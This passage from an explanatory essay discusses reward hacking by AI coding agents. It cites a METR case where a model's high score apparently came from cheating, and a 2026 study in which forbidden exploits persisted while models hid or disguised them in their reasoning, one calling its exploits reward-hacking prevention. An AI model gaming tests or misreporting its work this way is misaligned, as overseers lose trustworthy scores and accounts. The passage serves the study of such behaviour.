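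Permission from someone entitled to give it settles whether an agent misbehaved. A passing test, an "accepted" label, or a task description that doesn't mention the method is not permission. Even with permission, a high score is meaningful only if the permitted method does what someone needs. If METR had told GPT-5.6 Sol to pass by any means available, nobody could have accused the model of cheating, but an estimate of 270 hours would still not have shown that it could do seven weeks of an engineer's work.

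A clear rule against an exploit can also make an agent's own account of its work less reliable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on programming tasks with prompts that described three exploits and ranged from requesting them to forbidding them. As in the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, forbidding the exploits reduced their use but did not prevent it. When the prompts forbade the exploits, the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. One model described its own exploits as a way of preventing reward hacking.
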